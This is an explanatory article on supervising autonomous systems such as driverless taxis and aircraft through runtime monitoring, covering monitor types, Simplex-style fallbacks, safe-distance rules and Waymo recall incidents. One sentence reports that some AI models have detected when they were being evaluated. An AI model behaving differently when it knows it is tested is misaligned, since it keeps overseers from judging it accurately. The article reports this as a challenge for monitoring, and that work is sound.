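# Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems

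## What it means to supervise a system with data

Data-driven supervision means collecting data from an autonomous system while it runs and using that data to judge whether the system is behaving as intended, intervene when it is not, and correct the rules it works under. An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without continuous, direct human control, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery drone or a software agent that carries out office tasks.

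A monitor is a program that reads data from a running system and outputs a verdict on its state or behaviour. A supervisor also has the authority to act on that verdict. *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems* (Dell'Anna, 2021), a doctoral dissertation at Utrecht University, uses the term broadly. Its supervisor watches the system run, compares the system's behaviour with both its requirements and the objectives behind them, and then decides which requirements to revise.

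Most of the difficulty comes from learned components, the parts of a system that rely on a model fitted to data instead of written rules. A typical example is the part of a driverless taxi that detects pedestrians in camera images.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the question

Dell'Anna takes a classical account of correctness for conventional software from the requirements engineers Zave and Jackson: W, S ⊢ R. R is the requirements, S is the specification (the design decisions meant to satisfy them), and W is a set of assumptions about the world. The formula means that S must guarantee R whenever W holds. Engineers can sometimes prove this before release, but the guarantee depends on W being true. With a learned component, S is also in doubt, because nobody wrote down what the component will do. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches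 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that developers usually turn to machine learning because they could not specify the task in full. A rule about the values of individual neurons would also be of little use to a safety engineer.

That leaves testing, but no test campaign can cover every situation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, therefore treats monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. The paper mainly covers generative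 AI but describes the concepts as relevant to other machine learning too.

The surroundings also change after testing. In data drift, or covariate shift, the frequency of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between each input and its right answer, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. In concept drift, the relation between input and answer changes, for example if a city gives an existing road marking a new meaning. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that the machine changes too, for instance when a sensor mounting wears and starts to vibrate.

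Software updates can have the same effect. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a case that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out, although no engineer had written a rule telling it to pass school buses.

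### Record, judge, intervene, revise

Supervision runs as a loop with four steps, and the same loop turns at very different speeds.

Supervision first requires a record of the taxi's inputs, internal states, actions and outcomes. Cameras and other sensors supply inputs many times a second. The internal states are the numbers in the neural networks' intermediate layers and the confidence score that comes with each output. Actions include braking and changing lane. Outcomes, such as a collision, a traffic citation or a car stuck across a junction, matter most but arrive last. Naveed and colleagues observe that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators use proxies such as drift in the inputs.

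The data a supervisor keeps limits what it can later find out. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules define a recorder that stores the status and operation of the vehicle's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. This record is suited to reconstructing a crash, but it would not expose a fault that builds up over weeks. To cover a longer period, the department asks companies applying to run driverless cars for their test miles, collision reports, and records of braking events and immobilised vehicles.

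Judging a system from data can take anywhere from milliseconds to months. A program can check each camera image before the car acts on it, using the image itself or the network's internal states. Engineers can also compare how often an event happened this month with its earlier frequency, which requires data on actions and outcomes from the whole fleet. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the questions that practitioners have not settled.

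Intervention is a separate step, and a correct verdict does not guarantee it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and carried on. It lacked a suitable fallback, which is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping safely, that a system switches to when a monitor detects a problem. People can also intervene, but more slowly. Remote assistance, in which a person helps a vehicle that cannot resolve a situation, takes seconds or minutes. The operator can withdraw cars from some roads within hours. A regulator can go further. Under California's updated rules, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes them, the DMV may limit a fleet's size, locations, speed or permitted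 weather.

Revision changes the system, or the limits on it, for every later trip. In the flood case, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation the same day through weather controls and map changes. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The response to the school-bus fault took longer. Field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, and Waymo released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, it knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November, when the fix was still rolling out.

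### Four ways for a taxi to depart

A departure occurs when a system operates outside what its makers designed or trained it for, or outside what it has permission to do. The two kinds can look alike to a bystander, but they require different data.

If the taxi drives into fog that its approval excludes, it has left its operational design domain (ODD), even if it drives perfectly. The ODD is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the taxi is meant to work. California requires the manufacturer to name the ODD and to certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving autonomously outside the ODD. People set these limits and can change them quickly, as they did on the day of the flood, so a monitor has to check against the current version.

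The taxi may also meet a vehicle unlike any in its training data. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the mismatch in orientation between the two trucks led the cars' software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. It calls the scenario rare but doesn't say whether the training data held anything like it. No plausible restriction on roads and weather would have kept the cars from encountering the pickup.

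The taxi can misread ordinary scenes too. In April 2026, also in Phoenix, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Human drivers see such signs all the time, but only the training data could show how familiar they were to the model.

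Last, the taxi may obey its rules even when they don't achieve their purpose. A power cut in December 2025 darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 of them. Occasionally a car asked for remote confirmation before going on, a precaution from the early days of the service that had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests piled up, and Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the delayed replies had added to the congestion. Dell'Anna gives the example of a speed limit that every car obeys but that no longer keeps traffic safe or flowing after the weather changes. He proposes revising the limit without changing the cars.

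Real incidents do not always fit a single category. The school-bus fault involved both a new prediction method and an old priority rule, and Waymo fixed it by changing the priority. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put avoiding other hazards first, or both.

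### Three kinds of monitor, and a gap

Dario and colleagues divide monitors by the threat each one addresses, and their division fits the first three departures closely.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks stated operating conditions, such as the absence of fog. It usually uses extra sensors for things like position or weather, because a camera image alone often cannot show whether these conditions are met. Most ODD monitors are sets of explicit rules, so engineers can verify and certify them.

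An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, is meant to detect the strange truck. Dario and colleagues limit this monitor to checking the input and any accompanying information before the model processes anything. A change in brightness or blur is fairly easy to measure, but an unfamiliar kind of object is harder to detect because the monitor must interpret what the picture contains.

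They propose an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor for the misread sign. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct. Nobody can specify this set in advance, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input, so the monitor looks for symptoms of error in the model's internal states or output. These symptoms can include activations unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training, low confidence, or a detected object that appears and disappears from frame to frame.

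Many published "OOD detectors" read a model's internal states. Dario and colleagues move these into the OMS group because an engineer cannot tell from an alarm inside the model whether the input was odd or the model misinterpreted a normal one. Hodge and colleagues make similar distinctions but call the whole field out-of-distribution detection. Their examples are traffic signs: a Chinese sign shown to a car built for Europe, a sign too rare in the training images, and a sign that training failed to teach.

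None of the three monitors would have caught the failure during the power cut. Each checks whether a model is working in the right conditions or giving the right answer, but on that Saturday the cars could have identified every dark signal correctly and still helped to block the streets. The only way to detect that failure would be to collect outcomes from across the fleet and compare them with what the rule was meant to achieve.

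### How a monitor goes wrong

Whenever a monitor passes judgment on a scene, one of four things happens.

| | Monitor objects | Monitor does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi has misread the scene | Caught error | Missed detection |
| Taxi has read the scene correctly | False alarm | Correct pass |

Dario and colleagues turn three of these cells into measures by dividing each count by the total number of inputs. Caught errors give the safety gain, missed detections the residual hazard, and false alarms the availability cost, which is the share of inputs on which the system needlessly gives up a correct output. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's original error rate, because a monitor moves errors from the right-hand column to the left without improving the model. In their experiment on runway images, three monitors together caught about half the errors, but with a high availability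 cost of about 0.3.

As failures become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a monitor's alarms. Suppose the taxi misreads one scene in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those errors while flagging only 1% of the scenes that the taxi reads correctly. Out of a million scenes, it will catch 90 errors, miss 10 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. If each one stops the car or calls a person, the monitor itself will cause traffic problems. The San Francisco backlog shows how much worse this gets when the same trigger affects the whole fleet in the same hour.

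The table leaves out detection delay, which is the time, distance or number of events between a departure and its detection. At 40 mph a taxi covers about 18 metres a second, so it travels another 9 metres if an objection comes half a second late. An objection that comes after the collision still counts as a caught error. Across a fleet, the delay is the time between the first event and the recognition of a pattern, which was weeks in the school-bus case. A supervisor can shorten the delay by reacting after fewer events, but it will then react to chance more often.

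### What divides the five views

People who accept everything so far still disagree about what a supervisor must be able to show before its oversight counts as adequate. They give five main answers, and the school-bus fault helps tell them apart.

Those who want to keep the system within limits that engineers can prove safe would ask for a guarantee that no prediction, however wrong, can make the taxi move while the stop arm is out. Others rely on recognising unfamiliar conditions, and would want evidence that alarms coincide with the scenes a model cannot handle. A stopped school bus is a difficult case for them because it is a familiar sight. A third view is that the supervisor should use data to correct the rules themselves. Here, that means showing that it can detect when a rule about not holding up buses reduces safety, and can find a better one.

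Holders of the fourth view judge the system by its record in service. Waymo's Safety Board did something similar before deciding on the recall, when it looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Holders of the fifth view want a person to remain able to understand the system and intervene. They would ask whether anyone could have seen that the taxi was about to pull away, known why, and stopped it before it reached the children.

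## First view: keep the system inside limits that can be proved safe

According to *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a paper on aerospace software, methods for verifying large neural networks often give only weak guarantees about what the networks will do. Supporters of the first view think a supervisor can keep the system safe without stronger guarantees. The supervisor would be a small, verified program that can overrule the learned controller, the part that decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. If it can do this before harm becomes unavoidable, it doesn't need any information about how the controller reaches its decisions.

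In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe run-time assurance, in which a mechanism between the controller and the machine passes each command through unchanged unless it threatens a stated limit. Engineers only have to verify the mechanism, so the work doesn't grow with the complexity of the controller, and they don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This matters in commercial aviation, which demands strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, because no realistic amount of test flying could supply that evidence for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that the method is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

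### The Simplex architecture

Most of this work descends from a design called Simplex. Seto and colleagues used the name in 1998, and Lui Sha made the general argument for the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and want to use a faster program that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and they set a timer. When the program finishes, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The result is correct however bad the fast program is, and Sha points out that this would be true even if a person replaced the fast program.

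A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is the right one. Sha instead checks only whether a simple controller could still recover the machine after the command takes effect.

Simplex therefore needs a complex controller that does the work, a verified fallback, and a decision module that holds the switching rule. Many times a second, they go through the same steps:

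1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the machine would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the fallback could keep the machine within its limits from that state onwards, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the decision module rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies Simplex to autonomous vehicles and compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

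### Why the switch has to come early

The system has to switch to the fallback before the machine reaches a limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the machine within the recoverable set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

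For example, a taxi driving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m to stop if its fallback brakes at 4 m/s². A decision module that waited until the gap was exactly 50 m would switch too late, because it decides only once per cycle. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during it, the taxi covers another 2 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 51.5 m. The module therefore has to switch once the gap falls below about 53.5 m. Simplex designers commonly generalize this by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on the cycle length and how fast the state can change.

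The resulting guarantee works like a proof by induction. The taxi starts in a recoverable state, and the module only approves commands that lead to another one, so the taxi never reaches a state from which the fallback would fail. Hobbs and colleagues write this as

x(t₀) ∈ C ⟹ x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the state of the machine at time t, t₀ is the starting time, and C is a set of states that all satisfy the limits.

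This proof applies only if the equations describe the real brakes and road closely enough. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the fallback, and that the fallback always gets its computing time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

Engineers also have to work out which states are recoverable. They can calculate the set in advance, but for a complicated machine the calculation may be intractable or leave out many safe states. Alternatively, they can simulate the fallback from the predicted state while the machine is running and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further by replacing the advance proof of the fallback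 with checks during operation. This lets engineers use a fallback that works well but is hard to verify, including another neural network. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### A standard for aircraft

The standards body ASTM International adapted the idea for aviation in practice F3269, first published in 2017. NASA traces the practice to its own work on small drones between 2015 and 2017, which combined ground-collision avoidance, geofencing and forced landing under several monitors. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers any "complex function" that hasn't gone through normal aviation design assurance, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a component bought from the car industry.

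Four assured components surround the complex function: an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor that checks for misbehaviour, a switch that selects which output reaches the aircraft, and a recovery function, which is ASTM's term for the fallback. A person may replace either the complex function or the recovery function.

ASTM sets two boundaries, much like those in the taxi example. The outer one marks the acceptable limits, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole assurance system. The inner one is the threshold at which the monitor switches.

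According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, the committee that revised the standard wanted designers to establish coverage, meaning that every condition in which the complex function is supposed to operate has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid operation in that condition. The designer can avoid certifying the complex function itself, in this case a neural network, but must certify the assurance components around it to the same standard of rigour that the function would have needed.

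### A record in service: the F-16

The best-known service record for this approach comes from a system that supervises human pilots, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (Lockheed Martin, *Auto GCAS*). The pilot can override it.

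In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS could act on the flight path without detecting that the student was unconscious.

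The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company gave these figures as minimums when it announced a contract for Israel's F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the system entered service, officials projected that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk. By both counts, it has already saved more people than projected.

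This is strong evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft without understanding whoever is flying it. It is weaker evidence of how often the monitor fails, because the counts come from the system's developers and leave out crashes it missed and times it pulled up unnecessarily. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is an estimate.

### A safe distance between two cars

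A taxi's hazards move, so a terrain map won't help much. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), gives rules for keeping clear of other road users. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

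or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d: the smallest safe gap, in metres
- v: the speed of the rear car
- u: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b: the gentlest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards
- B: the hardest braking that the front car might apply

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

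Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During its response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 ≈ 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 m to stop, while the front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

With the front car stationary and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives the 53.5 m from the obstacle example. The formula is a Simplex switching rule that also accounts for another driver. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within its response time. The guarantee also depends on the front car staying within the assumptions. If it hits a parked lorry and stops almost instantly, it decelerates faster than B, and 43 m may not be enough.

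The same idea appears in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Researchers call the mechanism that enforces the limits a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe two versions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). One gives the program a list of safe actions before it chooses. The other lets it choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A program learning to follow traffic could try any acceleration that kept the gap above d, so it could learn by trial and error without having to crash. But if the program is never penalized for proposing unsafe actions, it may not learn to stop proposing them, so engineers may have to leave the shield on after training.

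### The Connected Dependability Cage

Distance rules need a list of the objects around the car, which in a driverless taxi usually comes from learned perception software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies monitoring and fallback to the perception software itself.

In this design, several different AI models each produce a list of the objects in the scene, and a function monitor checks whether the lists agree. To avoid alarms about objects that don't matter, the monitor calculates a "Safe Zone" around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and compares only the objects inside it. It checks each object's type, distance and dimensions across the models. If these differ by more than a hazard analysis allows, the monitor raises an alarm, and a voting mechanism excludes the model that disagrees with the majority.

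An anomaly monitor handles scenes that could mislead all the models at once. It uses a learned measure of how much a camera image differs from the training data. Its alarm switches the car to a rule-based program, which groups laser range measurements (LiDAR) into clusters and classifies them by shape, for example treating a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. The car can then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. An alarm from either monitor also saves the sensor data for retraining.

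The last layer is a remote control centre that oversees several cars. If a car can't resolve a problem, a human operator takes over responsibility and can change the car's driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive it remotely or send someone to the scene. The car gets responsibility back once the operator confirms that the problem is over.

The team tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. For the function monitor, they put a box in the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR model detected some points but did not label them. The monitor detected the disagreement when the box entered the Safe Zone, and the car made an emergency stop. For the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the team retrained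 the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

These demonstrations covered only two staged scenes and did not measure rates of missed detections or false alarms. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the rule-based program, which is the part of the design closest to a Simplex fallback. The car also carried only two AI models, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to trust. In the retraining test, the monitor raised no alarm, which shows that the scene had become familiar, but the paper doesn't report whether the ordinary driving software then stopped for the person on the ground.

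More fundamentally, the Cage also differs from Simplex in using a learned anomaly detector to decide when to use the fallback. No proof shows that the detector will raise the alarm in time, so the Cage lacks a safety proof even though it has the structure of a provably safe system.

### When the measurements are wrong

The most serious objection to the first view is that its proofs are about the true state of the world, while a monitor only gets an estimate. Suppose the front car in the RSS example is travelling at 18 m/s but perception estimates 20 m/s. The safe gap is about 48 m, but the monitor will accept 43 m. If perception fails to detect the car, the monitor has no gap to check.

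One reply is to include the error in the calculation. Hobbs and colleagues describe safe sets that hold for every state within a stated range of uncertainty. This method can handle a speed reading that is wrong by 2 m/s by requiring a longer gap, but it can't handle a car that is missing from the list.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, suggest giving the monitor different data from the component it checks. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system whose neural network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A monitor could use the weather and time of day, and ignore both the images and the network's output. It would have to predict trouble early enough for the contingency plan to work. However, Torfah and colleagues train such monitors on simulated runs, so although the monitor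 does not depend on the camera, it is another component fitted to data.

Auto GCAS avoids much of this problem because terrain is fixed and mapped in advance, but it still depends on working inputs. A Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, before Taiwan had fitted the system, and many people asked whether it would have saved the pilot. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because it can't act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

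On the road, the nearest equivalent to a terrain map is probably a direct range measurement. LiDAR can detect a solid object ahead without a model to classify it. This works well for avoiding collisions, but the vehicle will also stop for harmless objects. It doesn't help when an object's meaning matters more than its position, as with a ramp-closure sign.

### Wrongs that are not physical limits

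A car can keep a safe distance from everything and still break the law, for example by creeping past a stopped school bus without ever coming within braking distance of a child.

Supporters reply that many laws and permit conditions can also be written as limits. "Speed must be zero while the stop arm is out" is as easy to enforce as a safe gap, if the taxi can detect the arm. Nagarajan and colleagues list altitude, speed, area and duration of flight among the things run-time assurance can bound.

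Rules that call for judgement, such as giving way to a police officer's gesture, are harder to write as limits. Limits would not have helped in the San Francisco power cut either, because the cars were already following their rules. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, accepts that monitors may not recognise anything beyond their specification. She proposes that people inspect failures, revise the specification and adapt the monitor to it. That is sensible, but it means a proof of safety covers only the failures that people have already specified.

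### The cost of caution

Proofs assume the worst case, which usually doesn't happen. At 20 m/s, a gap of 43 m is just over two seconds of driving. Much of it comes from assuming that the taxi brakes at 4 m/s² and the car in front at 8 m/s². If the taxi could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 14 m. When another driver merges into the 43 m gap, the taxi has to brake, even if nobody was in danger.

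Simplex has the same trouble. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes Simplex's traditional recovery regions as conservative and notes that calculating the reachable states gives the complex controller more room, though this takes computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick algebraic checks need very little computation at run time but become more conservative when the safety certificates behind them are restrictive.

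Another reply is to intervene less. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a command only as far as safety requires, so a taxi might accelerate more gently instead of braking hard. Auto GCAS waits as long as it can before intervening. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Waiting reduces needless interventions but leaves less room for errors in the map, the sensors or the model of the aircraft.

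The harm from a false alarm also depends on the fallback. A taxi that stops on a quiet street mostly wastes time, but one that stops on a freeway or in front of an ambulance creates a new danger. Engineers who treat stopping as the safe state need to show that it is safe where the taxi stops.

### The test of adequacy

On this view, supervision is adequate if its designers can prove that the system will stay within stated limits whatever its learned controller commands. They must show that, in every condition where the system may operate, a monitor will detect that it is approaching a limit while a fallback still has enough time and space to keep it from crossing. They must also state what the proof assumes about sensors, brakes and other road users, and show that those assumptions hold where the system operates. If they can't show all of this for some condition, the system should not operate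 in that condition.

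## Second view: recognise when conditions are unfamiliar

The proofs behind the first view apply only while their assumptions about sensors, brakes and other road users hold. Supporters of the second view want the supervisor to check those assumptions while the system is running. They worry most about the assumption that a learned component is receiving inputs like those in its training data.

Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right for the training examples, but does not ensure that they are right for other inputs. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a simulated emergency-braking system whose neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. All 8,160 training images had the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. Tests on similar images can show how accurate the network is in light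 rain. The network will still output a distance at a setting of 60, but those tests do not show whether that distance is accurate.

Hodge and colleagues call the usual premise that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution the "closed-world assumption". A taxi on public roads can't rely on it. The second view holds that a learned component can be trusted only in the region its training data cover, so the supervisor must detect when the component has left that region and switch to a fallback or call a person. This view also assumes that systems tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, which is disputed.

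### Turning operating conditions into checks

The most direct approach is to list the operating conditions and check each against a limit. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an operational design domain (ODD) into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. For example, the taxonomy includes the range of speeds at which a car may drive, and the ontology includes how its tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relationships are much harder to specify, especially when they involve the weather. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 dissertation at the University of Waterloo, notes that existing methods did not express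 the ODD directly in numbers.

Suppose a taxi's records include fast driving in dry weather and slow driving in heavy rain, but no fast driving in heavy rain. Separate limits on speed and rainfall would allow the missing combination. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, avoid this by deriving the ODD from the records themselves. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and rainfall, and the method works as follows:

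1. Engineers set aside some records for calibration and remove near-duplicates from the rest.
2. The software places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each remaining record. The kernel equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Kernels are wide where records are dense and narrow where a record is isolated.
3. The software combines the kernels into one number between 0 and 1, the affinity, for any condition.
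4. If a condition that engineers have labelled as outside the ODD has too high an affinity, the software repeatedly shrinks the kernel that contributes most until the affinity is low enough.
5. The software uses the set-aside records to choose a threshold, and counts every condition with an affinity at or above it as inside the ODD.

The affinity of a condition x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

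where αᵢ(x) is the height of the i-th kernel at x and N is the number of kernels. If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others almost nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Fast driving in heavy rain is far from every record, so its affinity is close to 0.

A simpler method draws the tightest convex boundary around the records, like a rubber band around pins, but this includes any gap in the middle. Christensen and colleagues compared this method with the kernel method on aircraft collision-avoidance data, using a dangerous region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from closest approach. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of held-out points from this region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after engineers labelled points in the region as outside.

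The kernel method also tends to reject conditions that the records don't cover. Christensen and colleagues built an ODD from 622,110 recorded states of the system's vertical component, for which they already knew the intended ODD. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the intended ODD. But with a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of familiar conditions, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that did belong, because large parts of the ODD were missing from the records.

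The derived region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous condition stays inside the region if the records include it, unless somebody labels it as outside. A safe condition that nobody recorded will usually stay outside.

Simulation can supply the missing information about performance. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a runway's centreline. The paper's software runs the whole system in a flight simulator and builds a statistical map of the conditions in which it stays safe. Each run takes about three minutes, so the software concentrates on conditions near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe.

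Engineers then turn the map into rules that a monitor can check as the aircraft moves. One of He and Schumann's two networks had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors when the aircraft was far to the opposite side. If the active network doesn't meet its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other one can, and switches to a verified fallback if neither can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, similarly proposes setting a monitor's thresholds from tests around known failure modes.

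Engineers can also train a monitor on simulated runs, as Torfah and colleagues did for Boeing's TaxiNet, to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its safe conditions. They then search for runs where the monitor is wrong, add them to the training data and repeat.

### Four ways to score an input

Speed and rainfall are single numbers, but a camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody can write a sensible limit for each pixel. Detectors therefore reduce an image to one score, which should be higher when the image is less familiar. Most base the score on output confidence, reconstruction error, distance between internal features, or disagreement among several models.

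Output confidence is the cheapest to compute. A network that classifies objects first produces a raw output zₖ for each class k, such as "truck" or "bus". The softmax function converts these into proportions that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The score is 1 minus the largest proportion. If the raw outputs for truck, car and bus are 4, 1 and 0, the network assigns 0.94 to "truck" and the score is 0.06. This assumes that the network becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but networks can be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data.

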